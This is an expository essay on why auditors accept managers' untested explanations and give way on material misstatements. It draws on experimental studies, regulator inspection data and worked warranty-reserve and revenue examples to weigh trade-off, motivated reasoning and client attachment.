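| Comparison | The company recorded $43.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Inquiry | The CFO cites a 10% price rise on 1 July | $3.0 million |
| Size check | With even sales through the year, the rise would add $2.0 million at most | At least $1.0 million |
| Corroboration | Invoices show the new price on only a quarter of sales since July, which adds $0.5 million | $2.5 million |

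If the auditor takes the explanation on trust, the steps in the last two rows never happen. The auditor writes "increase due to July price rise, appears reasonable" and moves on. The company did raise its prices, as the CFO said, but the rise explains only a sixth of the gap. The other $2.5 million could be next year's sales recorded too early.

The CFO's explanation was plausible from the start, because companies do raise prices and higher prices do increase revenue. It might also have fit other facts the auditor knew, such as a competitor raising its prices in the spring. But the competitor would have done that whether or not this company followed, so it does little to show whether the company raised its prices or recorded sales early. Invoices at the new price, with matching payments from customers, would corroborate the explanation, because the auditor would be unlikely to find them if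 it were false.

In practice, consistency and corroboration are harder to tell apart than this. The American Institute of CPAs writes the standards for audits of private US companies. According to Journal of Accountancy, these standards allow an auditor to corroborate an explanation partly by comparing it with what the auditor already understands about the business. That is sensible if the auditor's understanding is detailed and came from somewhere other than the CFO. But it also lets a hurried auditor say an explanation has been checked when it is only consistent with what the auditor already thought.

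As many as a third of auditors may not always follow up a client's explanation, according to a 2010 study by Trompeter and Wright cited in Journal of Accountancy. An auditor who skips the check once a year would count toward that third, so the share of explanations that go unchecked may be smaller. A 2013 research review by Messier, Simon and Smith found that even experienced auditors fail to look for more evidence when an explanation seems plausible, and that they tend to give the client's explanation too much weight compared with other evidence.

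### Why a reason can feel like evidence

Thinking of reasons why something might be true makes it seem more likely. Koonce (1990), in *Belief perseverance in audit analytical review*, ran two experiments in which auditors considered an innocent cause for an unusual change in a company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of goods sold. Auditors who had to write down why that cause might be right came to believe in it more, and those who had to write down why it might be wrong came to believe in it less, though neither group learned any new facts about the company by writing.

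This is a problem for auditors because writing explanations is part of their job. A junior auditor who writes three sentences on how a July price rise would increase revenue may become more convinced of that explanation, and the reviewer then reads a paragraph that looks like analysis.

Some auditors argued both for and against the explanation. The second argument may have influenced them more, although Koonce had predicted that the first would. If that holds up, an auditor should finish with the case against the explanation. Auditors also found it harder to begin with the case against, perhaps because people need to understand how an explanation works before they can attack it.

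A habit of agreeing may even carry over from one subject to an unrelated one. In *The Role of Behavioral Mind-Sets on Auditors’ Professional Skepticism*, Brown (2013) asked 83 auditors to imagine a planning meeting with the engagement partner and write short replies to proposals about scheduling and other arrangements. Brown worded the proposals so that one group would naturally support them and the other would oppose them.

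The company's controller then told the auditors about a problem with the controls over revenue. The problem was on the border between two levels of severity, and the controller chose the milder one. Auditors who had just been supporting proposals found the controller's explanation more adequate and rated the problem as less serious than auditors who had just been opposing proposals did.

The effect was minimal when the problem might have been a material weakness, the most serious category. That is somewhat reassuring, but milder problems matter too, because auditors don't have to tell the audit committee about problems below a certain severity. Several well-known priming effects in psychology have also failed to replicate, so a single dissertation is weak support for changing how firms run planning meetings.

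Auditors may also want to believe the explanation. Glover, Prawitt and Wilks (2004), in *Why Do Auditors Over-Rely on Weak Analytical Procedures*, asked 68 auditors whether an auditor would rather find a significant difference or none. Fifty-six said none and nine said a difference. A significant difference means more work, which the auditor can avoid by accepting a good explanation. Journal of Accountancy gives the example of an auditor who is over budget on an account and has to judge whether the client's explanation is "reasonable". That word is vague enough that the auditor could accept a convenient explanation in good faith.

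Glover and colleagues tested how this preference affects auditors' view of the evidence. Audit seniors estimated a lender's interest revenue using a crude method based on one combined loan balance for the whole year. The accounts contained a material misstatement, but some seniors' estimates came out close to the company's figure anyway. Those seniors rated the evidence as stronger than the seniors whose estimates revealed a difference, although the method was equally crude for both groups.

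All the seniors then did a more precise calculation, by quarter and type of loan, which exposed the misstatement. The seniors who had seen no difference now lowered their rating of the crude method to about where the others had rated it from the start. They evidently knew enough to see its weakness but hadn't looked for it while they liked the answer. In a second experiment, auditors who had to describe the method's weaknesses before seeing the result rated it lower. The same prompt had no effect on graduate students, who presumably didn't know what to look for.

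An explanation can be hard to discard once an auditor has accepted it. Journal of Accountancy describes a 2016 study by Brewster of auditors who listened carefully to a client's lies. Those who didn't understand the business well were less likely to spot the lies, and later recalled them instead of accurate facts they had worked out themselves. When such an auditor checks the CFO's next explanation against what they know about the business, some of that knowledge may come from the CFO's previous explanation.

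### What auditors notice about the explanation

A manager who puts a number on an explanation makes it easier to test. If the furniture maker's CFO says that the price rise added $2.0 million, the auditor can see that $1.0 million is still unexplained. Anderson, Kadous and Koonce (2004), in *The role of incentives to manage earnings and quantification in auditors' evaluations*, examined whether auditors use such numbers. They gave 113 experienced auditors an innocent explanation from management for an unexpected change in revenue. They varied whether the explanation was quantified and whether the managers had incentives to manage earnings.

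The researchers had expected both to matter in combination, but only the incentives did. Auditors were right to care about them, since a manager whose bonus depends on revenue is a less reliable source on revenue. But when the incentives looked harmless, auditors failed to use the information in the quantified explanation about whether the cause was big enough. An honest CFO with no bonus at stake can still offer a cause that accounts for only $2.0 million of a $3.0 million gap.

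Experience seems to help auditors discount what management tells them. Brown says "persuasion knowledge", or familiarity with how people try to persuade, is one thing that affects whether an auditor finds management convincing, and cites an experiment by Kaplan, O'Donnell and Arel (2008). In that experiment, management could present the company's internal controls more favourably than an objective benchmark did. Less experienced audit seniors rated the controls as more reliable when management's view was favourable, but more experienced seniors didn't change their judgments.

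This seems to conflict with the review's finding that experienced auditors also accept plausible explanations. The benchmark may explain the difference, because an experienced auditor who can compare management's view with an independent one knows which to discount. In the warranty dispute, nobody outside the company has failure data for the new design, so experience may give less protection.

A manager's confidence can also persuade auditors, apparently in the situations where it should persuade them least. Aghazadeh and Joe (2022) studied this in *Auditors' response to management confidence and misstatement risk*. In *Pulling the wool over the auditors’ eyes*, Amble (2015) gave an early account of research by Joe and colleagues, in which 67 senior auditors audited an imaginary company that was either high-risk or low-risk. Its managers began their explanations with phrases such as "I am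 absolutely certain" or "I suppose".

At the high-risk company, auditors who heard the confident version relied on the explanation more, and they planned fewer tests and less reliable ones. At the low-risk company, confidence made no difference. Joe's explanation is that auditors know they should ignore a confident manner, try hardest to do so when the risk is high, and so keep the manner in mind. (Jurors who hear a judge strike out a piece of testimony may have the same problem.)

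A more mundane possible explanation is that auditors already plan less testing for low-risk clients, so confidence may have had little testing left to reduce. An earlier dissertation, *Expressed Confidence and Skepticism*, reports the same pattern, although it had predicted that auditors would treat confidence as a warning sign at clients with weak controls and as a good sign at clients with strong ones. It appears to belong to the same line of research, so it adds little independent confirmation.

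Managers also have to explain misstatements that the auditor has already found. Even if the amount is no longer in dispute, the cause still matters, because an auditor who suspects fraud should distrust much more than one account. Hamilton, Smith and Carlisle (2024), in *Explaining Away Intentional Misstatements*, distinguish an excuse, which makes the misstatement seem unintentional ("I forgot to include the contract"), from a justification, which makes it seem appropriate ("The contract didn't belong in this year's figures").

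In two experiments, managers concealing fraud by omission chose excuses over justifications, and the excuses made auditors less skeptical, particularly about omissions. An excuse such as forgetting is also unusually hard to check, because forgetting leaves no document behind. But the auditor can still look for a pattern. If a manager says they forgot four contracts in a year, and each would have reduced profit, they probably left them out deliberately.

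### Checking the sums and leaving the assumption

An auditor can do a lot of work on an explanation without testing it. Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous (2015), in *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers*, interviewed 24 very experienced auditors to find out why audits of estimates keep going wrong despite heavy investment by firms and regulators. The problem, as their title suggests, is that auditors verify the numbers management supplies. The researchers link this practice to institutional pressures, not only to individual carelessness.

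Suppose the CFO calculates the warranty reserve by multiplying units under warranty, the share expected to fail, and the cost of a repair.

| Input | CFO's figure | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| Units under warranty | 100,000 | Sales records agree |
| Share expected to fail | 5% | A memo from the company's engineers gives 5% |
| Cost per repair | $400 | Repair invoices agree |
| Reserve | $2.0 million | The multiplication is correct |

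The dispute is entirely about the 5%, and the engineers' memo only repeats the company's claim, though the file looks thorough because each line has a document behind it. If 8.5% of the units fail, the reserve should be $3.4 million. To test the estimate, the auditor would have to ask where the engineers got the 5%, compare it with returns of the new model so far, or check how accurate the engineers' earlier predictions were.

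Verifying the other inputs is still useful, because a company can also miscount its units. The danger is that verifying three inputs makes the fourth seem more credible. *Auditor Mindsets and Audits of Complex Estimates* (Griffith, Hammersley and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in which auditors got better at identifying unreasonable estimates when an intervention made them think differently, and the improvement didn't come from simply working harder.

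Sometimes an auditor checks an explanation, but the method is too weak to test it. Glover and colleagues cite a 2000 review of audit working papers by the Panel on Audit Effectiveness, which found that auditors relied on analytical procedures as the main or only detailed test in about a quarter of audit areas. In about 20% of those cases, the procedures were too weak for the job. An auditor who tries to corroborate the furniture maker's price rise by noting that revenue also grew the year before is using a similarly weak check.

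Other checks are weak because the document came from an unreliable source. In the frauds at the Italian food company Parmalat and the American carpet cleaner ZZZZ Best, according to Glover and colleagues, the auditors apparently relied on faxed or photocopied documents that turned out to be fraudulent, when they could have insisted on originals. These auditors did more than ask management, because they obtained documents that supported its account, but they did not make sure that the documents came from anyone else.

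### What inspectors find

Regulators who inspect audit files are well placed to see when an auditor accepted an explanation without evidence, although they don't count these cases separately. According to a 2017 PCAOB staff brief cited in Journal of Accountancy, inspectors had seen some auditors look only for evidence that supported management's judgments.

The PCAOB's most widely used measure is the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency, meaning that inspectors believed the firm signed its opinion without obtaining enough appropriate evidence to support it. An untested explanation for a large balance could produce such a finding, but so could a sample that was too small or a control that nobody tested.

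By this measure, the largest firms have improved. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Flook, 2026) reports a combined rate of 8% for Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC in the 2025 inspections, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023. The other two annually inspected firms had much higher rates, 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the PCAOB's staff saw continued improvement across a broad range of firms.

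*Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, questions these results. It notes that EY's deficiency rate fell from 37% to 28% and then to 5% in two years, and that the earlier trend would have put the four firms' combined rate between 14% and 17%. The post calculates that the odds that chance alone produced the combined fall from 2024 to 2025 are about 1 in 14,000.

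The post suggests that the inspectors' overseers may have changed more than the auditors have. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget. Firms can challenge draft findings in private, and the four reports are dated across nine weeks, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. The post describes this as speculation about a confidential process. Better audits and softer inspections could both have contributed to the falling deficiency rate, and outsiders can't tell how much each did. Whatever the mix, the fall is poor evidence that auditors now check what managers tell them.

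In Britain, the FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* reported that 79% of 116 inspected audits needed no more than limited improvements, the same share as a year earlier. Three needed significant improvements, down from ten. The table shows how often inspectors had findings about an area when they examined it.

| Area of the audit | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| Impairment of non-current assets | 47% | 49% |
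| Provisions, including expected credit losses | 50% | 30% |
| Inventory | 48% | 26% |
| Revenue | 19% | 24% |

Impairment is the area most relevant to untested explanations. A company has to write an asset down if it is worth less than the amount in the accounts, and it usually estimates that worth from its own forecasts. Impairment findings most often concerned how auditors evaluated and challenged key assumptions and judgments. Results for provisions, the British term for liabilities such as a warranty reserve, improved a good deal. Revenue findings had no common theme, so the rise in that row may have little to do with managers' explanations.

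The FRC also says the audits fell short because auditors relied too much on assumed knowledge and the previous year's work, and underestimated how much evidence their conclusions needed. Its list of causes includes confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, and familiarity bias. These explanations fit the experiments well, but they may not be complete. Auditors explaining a poor file might find it easier to admit to a bias than to say they expected an argument with the client.

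### When is it reasonable to take a manager's word?

Managers know their business better than the auditor does, and most of what they say about it is true. An auditor who demanded documents for every remark would never finish, and would annoy the people whose help the audit depends on. Inspection findings also don't prove that the accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality, the audit profession's own body, says in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that the findings give useful information about firms' compliance with professional standards and regulations, but aren't meant as a comprehensive assessment of a firm.

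Even if all of this is true, it gives little support for accepting an explanation for an unusual figure. Managers' overall record is the wrong guide here because the auditor is asking about cases that already look odd. A manager with something to hide will usually offer a plausible explanation too. In an invented example, auditors ask about 100 unexpected differences, ten of which come from misstatements.

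| Stage | Innocent differences | Misstatements | Share that are misstatements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor finds a difference | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Manager offers a plausible innocent explanation | 90 | 8 | 8% |
| Documents support the explanation | 85 | 1 | 1% |

Hearing the explanation barely changed the odds of a misstatement, but checking it changed them a lot. An auditor who accepts all 98 explanations will be right 90 times, which feels like a good record, but will miss eight of the ten misstatements. The check also shows where to look next, because seven of the 12 explanations that the documents don't support conceal misstatements.

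Real data on internal controls show a similar pattern, with managers usually right about how severe a problem is but often wrong about the serious ones. Brown cites a study by Bedard and Graham (2011) of 3,990 control deficiencies in auditors' working papers. Of the problems that clients discovered themselves, managers initially rated only 13.6% as less severe than the auditor eventually did. But they underrated 64.8% of the problems that turned out to be significant deficiencies, and 71.4% of the material weaknesses.

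That contrast arises partly because a problem that belongs in the lowest category can't be underrated. The auditor's final rating may also be wrong. Even so, an auditor who trusted managers' ratings because they were accurate six times out of seven would have misjudged most of the serious problems.

It is rational for an auditor to accept an explanation without checking it when the check would cost more than the expected loss from skipping it. Suppose a check costs $3,000 and 8% of such explanations are wrong. The auditor should skip the check if a missed error would cost $20,000, an expected loss of $1,600, but should check if it would cost $1 million, an expected loss of $80,000. The chance of error also depends on who gives the explanation and what it is about. An explanation from a warehouse manager with no stake in reported profit, about a routine matter the auditor has tested for years,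 deserves more trust than a CFO's explanation of a new product's failure rate.

According to Journal of Accountancy, checking a plausible but wrong explanation can also lead the auditor into expensive tests of the wrong thing, and a tight time budget may then leave no time to explore other causes. The auditor can reduce that risk by listing possible causes before asking the manager for an explanation. In the furniture example, an auditor who had already considered that sales might have been recorded early would check deliveries around the year end as well as July's prices.

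An auditor who misjudges whether an explanation is worth checking is unlikely to learn this from experience. Most unchecked explanations are true, and many of the false ones are never discovered, so skipping the check usually looks like a sensible way to save time. An auditor who considers only the audit firm's own costs will also check too little, because investors bear much of the loss when an explanation is false.

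## What pushes auditors to give way on material items

An auditor who accepts an untested explanation may never learn that the accounts are wrong. The partner in the warranty dispute can't plead ignorance, because the audit team has found a material misstatement of $1.4 million and the CFO still hasn't produced any failure data. Why would a partner in that position sign a clean opinion on a $2.0 million reserve?

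The partner may be making a deliberate trade-off, knowing the reserve is too low but deciding that keeping the client is worth the risk. Another possibility is motivated reasoning, in which someone who wants to reach a conclusion finds reasons to believe it. The partner wants to agree with the CFO, starts to find the redesign argument persuasive, and ends up thinking $2.0 million is about right. Or the partner may be attached to the client, having worked with the CFO for so long that the company's problems feel like the partner's own.

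| | Deliberate trade-off | Motivated reasoning | Attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve the partner privately believes in | $3.4 million | Close to $2.0 million | $3.4 million if the partner is doing a favour, less if the partner simply trusts the CFO |
| The partner gives way more when | More income is at stake | The rules leave room for a defensible argument | The relationship is closer |

These explanations overlap. Money and friendship can make an auditor want to agree, and wanting to agree can bias the auditor's judgment through motivated reasoning. The same bonus might lead one partner to sign off on a figure they think is wrong and another to sincerely come to believe it is right. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to find out what reserve each partner privately thinks is right, but in audit experiments they have mostly asked auditors what adjustment they would propose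 or accept.

### Do auditors know they are giving way?

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argued that most professionals are unaware of the pressures that gradually build up on them to slant their conclusions, although every profession has a Machiavellian fringe. They call this process "moral seduction". An audit partner lets a small point go one year and a slightly larger one the next, feeling justified each time. To professionals in this position, complaints about conflicts of interest look like ignorant attacks by outsiders.

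If this is right, an auditor's sincere statement that the fee made no difference is very weak evidence that it didn't. Such denials don't support the theory either, because an auditor whom the fee didn't influence would say the same thing. Dishonesty would explain some of Moore and colleagues' examples just as well. In 2000, when the American stock market was falling, 99% of brokerage analysts' recommendations were still "strong buy", "buy" or "hold". The analysts may have believed their recommendations, or they may have knowingly given the ratings their banks wanted.

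Better evidence comes from experiments that compare people's public statements with their private conclusions. Someone who slants a public statement on purpose should stop when given a clear incentive to be objective. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) found that affiliation with an interested party influenced people's judgments even when they had such an incentive. Their public and private judgments were consistent, which suggests that they believed their own biased assessments. However, these experiments were about conflicts of interest in general, and the findings may not apply in the same way to audit partners, who have training, a file to complete and a reviewer to satisfy.

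The 2006 argument also met opposition within the field from Nelson, who replied that people should trust the profession and collect more data before reforming the system. In *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (Bazerman, Moore and colleagues, 2006), the original team answered that doing nothing was riskier than reform. Neither position depends entirely on whether auditors yield knowingly, because a conflict of interest could be worth removing even if most of them do.

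### Fees, bonuses and the threat of replacement

The financial explanation starts with the economist Linda DeAngelo, who argued in 1981 that the more future income auditors expect from a client, the less likely they are to report a problem they find.

The CFO of an American listed company doesn't formally choose the auditor, but can still have enough influence to make replacement a real threat. A KPMG survey in 2004 found that CFOs and controllers had more influence over the auditor's pay and retention than the audit committee did. Steven Salterio, a professor of auditing, thinks auditors' courage has also varied with demand for their work. He told Smith Business Insight, in *Client Confusion*, that auditors were more than willing to quit clients between 2003 and 2008, when new rules on internal controls had created more work than they could handle. This is an observation, not a measurement,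 but it is what the trade-off explanation predicts, since a partner with other clients waiting loses little by refusing to give way.

How much a partner loses when a client leaves also depends on the firm's pay scheme. Suppose a client brings in $500,000 of profit a year. Losing that client costs each partner $50,000 a year if ten partners in a local office share the office's profits equally, but only $500 if 1,000 partners share the whole firm's profits equally.

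Trompeter (1994), in *The Effect of Partner Compensation Schemes and Generally Accepted Accounting Principles*, gave 54 audit partners hypothetical disputes with clients and grouped the partners by how much their firms relied on local office profits when setting partners' pay. Partners whose pay was more closely linked to keeping clients were less likely to require corrections that reduced income.

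The study is unusual because it used real partners on their own pay schemes. But the partners weren't randomly assigned to their firms, and a firm that rewards local profits may also hire or train people differently. Trompeter also found signs that second-partner reviews varied between firms, and thought this might moderate the effect of pay.

For *The effects of performance-based profit-sharing schemes and client pressure* (2025), Das, Chong and colleagues ran an experiment in which they assigned each participant a pay scheme. The 95 American participants, all audit managers or above, played the partner on the audit of an electronics company in merger talks. The company had recorded a $2 million allowance for obsolete inventory, but the audit team estimated $7 million. Half the participants read that their bonus came from the local office's profits, and the rest read that it came from the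 whole firm's.

The researchers also varied the threat. In the explicit version, the CFO said that any adjustment beyond clear-cut errors was unacceptable, that a successful merger would probably mean a much higher audit fee, and that management would probably replace the audit firm if it reduced income. In the implicit version, the CFO didn't say this, but the partner had the same impression. Participants then stated the smallest allowance they would accept without qualifying their opinion.

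| Source of the partner's bonus | Implicit threat | Explicit threat |
|---|---|---|
| Local office's profits | $5.02 million | $4.39 million |
| Whole firm's profits | $5.30 million | $5.05 million |

Participants with a local bonus would have settled for a smaller correction, as would those who faced an explicit threat. Participants with both would have settled, on average, for $2.39 million of the $5 million correction. The statistical evidence for these effects isn't very strong. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction, and the effect of the explicit threat would narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance in a two-tailed test.

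The paper's main claim is that firm-wide pay protects auditors from explicit threats. The threat lowered the minimum by $630,000 in the local-bonus group and by about $250,000 in the firm-wide-pay group, but the difference between the drops was not statistically significant. The researchers relied on a planned contrast, which tests whether the four group averages follow a predicted pattern. Pay and pressure could produce much the same pattern by acting separately, so the result doesn't show that firm-wide pay weakens the effect of a threat.

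When Das and colleagues asked how much the participants' bonus depended on this audit, both groups gave the same average answer, 3.38 out of 4. Feeling dependent on the client is supposed to be why auditors concede, but the local group didn't feel more dependent than the other group, even though participants understood which profits paid their bonus. Perhaps some participants guessed the purpose of the paragraph about bonuses, a risk the researchers acknowledge.

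The participants also didn't seem to think the company was right. All but four of the 95 agreed, at least somewhat, that accounting rules required them to reduce its income. They seem to have made a trade-off rather than changed their minds, though a participant could believe some correction was necessary and still persuade themselves that half was enough.

Blay's 2005 experiment used a similar threat. According to Das and colleagues, the previous partner told auditors in the high-threat condition that management would probably hire a new auditor if it received a modified opinion. Das and colleagues count the experiment among the studies in which auditors acted as motivated reasoners. They also cite an experiment by Van Brenk and others in which auditing was better when profit pools were larger.

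The fee studies by Keune and Johnstone and by Braun fit the money explanation less well, since neither found that auditors were more lenient towards clients who paid more. A large fee gives an auditor more to lose by refusing, but it may also bring more scrutiny if the audit fails. Linking pay to a single client's survival doesn't bring that added scrutiny. A study described by the TUM School of Management (2020) concluded that overly strong pay incentives can reduce the quality of auditors' work, although monitoring within larger firms may offset this.

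### Does refusing really cost the client?

All these arguments assume that an auditor who refuses puts the relationship at risk. The 2014 field study, *Auditor-Client Disagreements and Independence*, in which most refusals did the relationship no harm, gives some reason to doubt it. Clients' pressure tactics were associated with damage to the relationship, so when a dispute does end badly, the CFO's threats may have done more harm than the auditor's refusal. (A bitter dispute could also produce both the threats and the damage.)

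The study can't show what would have happened if auditors had refused in the disputes where they gave way. If partners refuse mainly when they expect the client to accept the refusal, refusing will look safer than it is, because the dangerous refusals never take place.

An auditor's refusal to give way also needn't lead to a modified opinion, because the company usually records some adjustment and gets a clean one. Several studies that Das and colleagues cite link modified opinions to changes of auditor, so auditors may risk losing the client mainly when neither side will settle.

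Even a small risk of losing a client can matter to a partner. If the client is worth $2 million in future profit and there is a 5% chance that refusing to give way will lose the client, the expected cost of refusing is $100,000. A partner who thinks the chance is 40% will act as though refusing costs $800,000, and will never discover the mistake if they always give way.

The field study also found that auditors were more likely to keep their initial position when the issue was important, which is modestly reassuring about material items. This fits a deliberate trade-off, since a larger error brings a larger liability, but conscience would explain it equally well.

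### How a vague rule helps

Kunda, the psychologist whose 1990 paper much of this research relies on, thought that motivated people still try to be rational and want a justification that would persuade a "dispassionate observer". So how far a partner's view of the warranty reserve can move depends on what the rules and the evidence allow.

With 100,000 units and $400 repairs, as in the earlier calculation, the reserve depends on which period of claims the partner uses to estimate the failure rate.

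| Period of claims | Failure rate | Reserve | Shortfall against the recorded $2.0 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last three years | 8.5% | $3.4 million | $1.4 million |
| Last 12 months | 7.0% | $2.8 million | $0.8 million |
| Last six months | 5.5% | $2.2 million | $0.2 million |

If the accounting standard required three years of claims, a partner who wanted to accept $2.0 million would have to break it. Under a standard that requires only a best estimate, the partner can use the last six months, cite the new design as the reason, and arrive at a shortfall of $0.2 million, which nobody needs to correct. That reasoning might be right, because recent claims can be a better guide after a redesign. But new units may take more than six months to fail, and a partner looking for a way to agree is unlikely to spend long on that possibility.

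A reviewer could ask whether the partner would have chosen the same six months if the CFO had wanted a higher reserve, or check which period the partner chose before anyone objected.

Das and colleagues cite Hackenbrack and Nelson's 1996 study for the view that client pressure does more damage when the rules require a company to record something but leave latitude about the amount. Trompeter gives more direct evidence. In one of his cases, the client wanted to value marketable securities in direct violation of the rules. In another, it wanted to report a relatively small expense for bad debts under looser rules. Partners were more likely to require a reduction in income in the securities case. That is the expected result, though the cases also differed in other ways, and partners may simply feel differently about securities and bad debts.

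It doesn't prove that the partners deceived themselves. Trompeter suggests that specific rules create agreement within the profession, which makes a client's threat to switch auditors less credible. If every firm would insist on the same correction, the CFO gains nothing by leaving. A vague rule lets the CFO hope to find a more flexible auditor, so a partner concerned only with keeping the client would also concede more, even without believing the justification in the file.

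### Attachment to the client

Audit firms encourage partners to keep clients satisfied, and Salterio blames part of the problem on marketing. In customer relationship management, professionals learn to identify with the customer. This works well for lawyers, whose job is to take the client's side, but an auditor's main duty is to shareholders the auditor may never meet.

Koch and Salterio (2017), in *The Effects of Auditor Affinity for Client and Perceived Client Pressure*, studied whether identification affects proposed adjustments. According to the Smith School of Business, in *Auditor's Dilemma*, the main study involved 144 German auditors with at least four years' experience of signing opinions. The materials encouraged them to see the facts through the eyes of either the client or their own firm. Some auditors read that managers wanted them to consider the adjustments in the light of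 merger talks. Others read that managers wanted any further changes waived and had linked the auditor's reappointment to a successful merger. (Das and colleagues later borrowed this pressure for their own experiment, so the two results aren't fully independent.)

The researchers measured affinity with an attitude scale. Auditors with more affinity for the client proposed smaller adjustments, and so did those who faced the explicit demand. But the auditors' affinity partly predated the study. People who warm to clients may also be more agreeable, or may have had more honest clients in the past, and either could help explain their smaller adjustments.

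Liking a manager can also affect auditors' judgment. *Interpersonal Affect, Accountability and Experience in Auditor Fraud Risk Judgments* reports an experiment in which professional auditors thought fraud was less likely at a company when its manager was likeable. Likeability affected how inexperienced auditors interpreted evidence about the manager's character and attitudes. It did not affect how experienced auditors interpreted that evidence, and it had less effect on their overall judgment if they knew in advance that they would have to explain it. An earlier study cited in the paper, on the risk of obsolete inventory, found that dislike for a client affected the judgments of staff and seniors but not those of audit managers and partners. If partners are less susceptible, liking may affect audits mainly through the evidence that lower-ranking auditors pass up to them.

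A close relationship could also make an auditor braver, because a disagreement between people who trust each other is less likely to end the relationship. Van Elten found something like this in a laboratory game with 240 students. An investor put money into a business, a manager proposed how much to return, and an auditor could send messages before deciding whether to approve the manager's final offer. Some auditors stayed with the same manager for several rounds, while others switched managers. Those who stayed formed closer relationships, negotiated more constructively and were more willing to reject a bad outcome, but only if the rules gave them enough power over the manager.

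Playing several rounds with another student only weakly resembles a ten-year audit, and no one in the game could build a career by keeping a client. The finding is still evidence against the view that a close relationship with a client always compromises the auditor. A theoretical paper, *A Model of Professionally Motivated Investment in Auditor-Client Relationship-Building* (2026), likewise concludes that building a relationship can either improve or impair audit effort, partly because a good relationship makes effort more useful. Ricci (2017) also distinguishes serving a client well from accepting the accounting it prefers.

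### Why strong pressure sometimes backfires

Koch and Salterio also found that auditors who perceived intense pressure proposed larger adjustments, and they found a similar pattern when they re-analysed data from an earlier American experiment. This is compatible with their finding that explicit pressure reduced adjustments. The researchers decided which auditors received an explicit demand, but how intense the pressure felt depended on the auditor, and two auditors could react differently to the same demand.

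Koch and Salterio draw on Kunda's idea that people need a reasonable justification for the conclusions they want to reach. An auditor can accept a mild request and still feel independent. If the pressure feels excessive, the auditor can no longer feel independent while giving way, and pushes back to protect their self-image as a professional. Auditors with more affinity for the client were also more sensitive to how intense the pressure was, perhaps because they felt let down.

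A larger proposal could have other causes. The CFO's threats may have made the auditor suspicious, since a CFO with good failure data has little need for them. Or the auditor may expect hard bargaining and open high to have room to concede. These invented figures for the warranty dispute show how the explanations differ, starting with an auditor who yields to mild pressure.

| Reaction | Adjustment the auditor privately thinks is right | Adjustment proposed | Least the auditor would accept |
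|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding to mild pressure | $1.4 million | $0.9 million | $0.6 million |
| Resistance | $1.4 million | $1.4 million | $1.4 million |
| Suspicion | $1.8 million | $1.8 million | $1.8 million |
| Padding the opening bid | $1.4 million | $1.8 million | $0.6 million |

The proposal alone doesn't show whether an auditor is suspicious or is padding the figure to leave room for bargaining, although a suspicious auditor would hold out for much more. Padding seems the least likely of the three explanations, because auditors in other research were reluctant to inflate their proposals. Resistance and suspicion are both plausible and could easily occur together.

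The auditors' decisions may also have affected their ratings of the pressure. An auditor who has already decided to insist on the full correction has more reason to expect resistance, and so may rate the pressure as stronger. More sceptical auditors may also be quicker both to notice pressure and to demand corrections. Random assignment rules out these explanations for the effect of the explicit demand, but not for the pattern in auditors' own ratings of its intensity. The reversal is therefore less certain than the finding that explicit demands reduce adjustments.

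If auditors do push back, the accounts don't necessarily become more accurate. Suppose an auditor proposes a $0.9 million adjustment when the evidence supports $1.4 million. Raising it to $1.4 million in response to pressure would improve the audit by accident, but raising it to $1.8 million would make the adjustment too high instead of too low, unless the auditor also found evidence for the higher figure.

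### Running out of time

A deadline can make all of these problems worse. Suppose the company plans to announce its results on Friday and testing the failure data would take two weeks. The partner can delay the announcement, insist on a correction the CFO rejects, or decide that the redesign argument is good enough. The last choice is by far the easiest, and a partner who wants to finish the audit has a motive to find the argument convincing even if they don't care about the fee. Many companies also announce earnings before the audit is finished, so a late correction would mean publicly revising a profit that investors have already seen.

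But the CFO has a deadline too, and may need the signature more than the auditor needs the fee. This could be one reason why the CFOs in the deadline research by Bennett, Hatfield and Stefaniak were more willing to concede than the auditors. That comparison is between the two sides, so it doesn't show that a deadline makes either of them concede more than they would with more time. It does suggest that auditors shouldn't assume a deadline gives the company an advantage.

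Some of the time shortage begins long before the last week. Salterio told Smith Business Insight that firms that price audits too low fail to recover their fixed costs, and that they usually cut the time allocated to the audit first. A partner on such an audit may concede a point because nobody had time to establish it, and in the file this could look the same as giving in to the CFO.

### What a written case leaves out

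Most of these auditors read a few pages about an imaginary company and wrote down a number, without facing a client. Van Elten argues that such case experiments are well developed but do not easily reproduce important features of a real negotiation.

The final adjustment depends partly on how the other side replies. A participant in the experiment by Das and colleagues who would accept an allowance of $4.39 million might still open at $7 million, find that the CFO gives way, and record the whole correction. The participant's minimum is therefore the lowest allowance they would accept, which may differ from the one finally recorded. An auditor who meant to hold out for $6 million could also settle for less after several unpleasant meetings.

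The stakes are also imaginary. Participants couldn't lose a client or a bonus, and Salterio argues that the effects should be stronger when "there is really money on the table". But they also couldn't be sued, fined or embarrassed by an inspector, and those risks make auditors less willing to give way. The experiments could therefore either overstate or understate how readily auditors give way.

The experiment by Das and colleagues also had no comparison group without pressure. When asked whether the CFO was exerting tremendous pressure, participants who received only the implicit threat scored 6.00 out of 7, and those who received the explicit threat scored 6.35. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of strong pressure, and the gap between the auditor's $7 million estimate and the $5.30 million minimum in the best group has no clear explanation. Some of it may come from pressure and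 some from ordinary tolerance for error, since participants chose their own materiality level.

Partners decide whether to waive a material item, but they are hard to recruit. Only 11 of the 95 participants were partners, and the researchers recruited them all through a commercial online panel. Trompeter's 54 partners suit the question better, but they took part more than 30 years ago, before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and PCAOB inspections.

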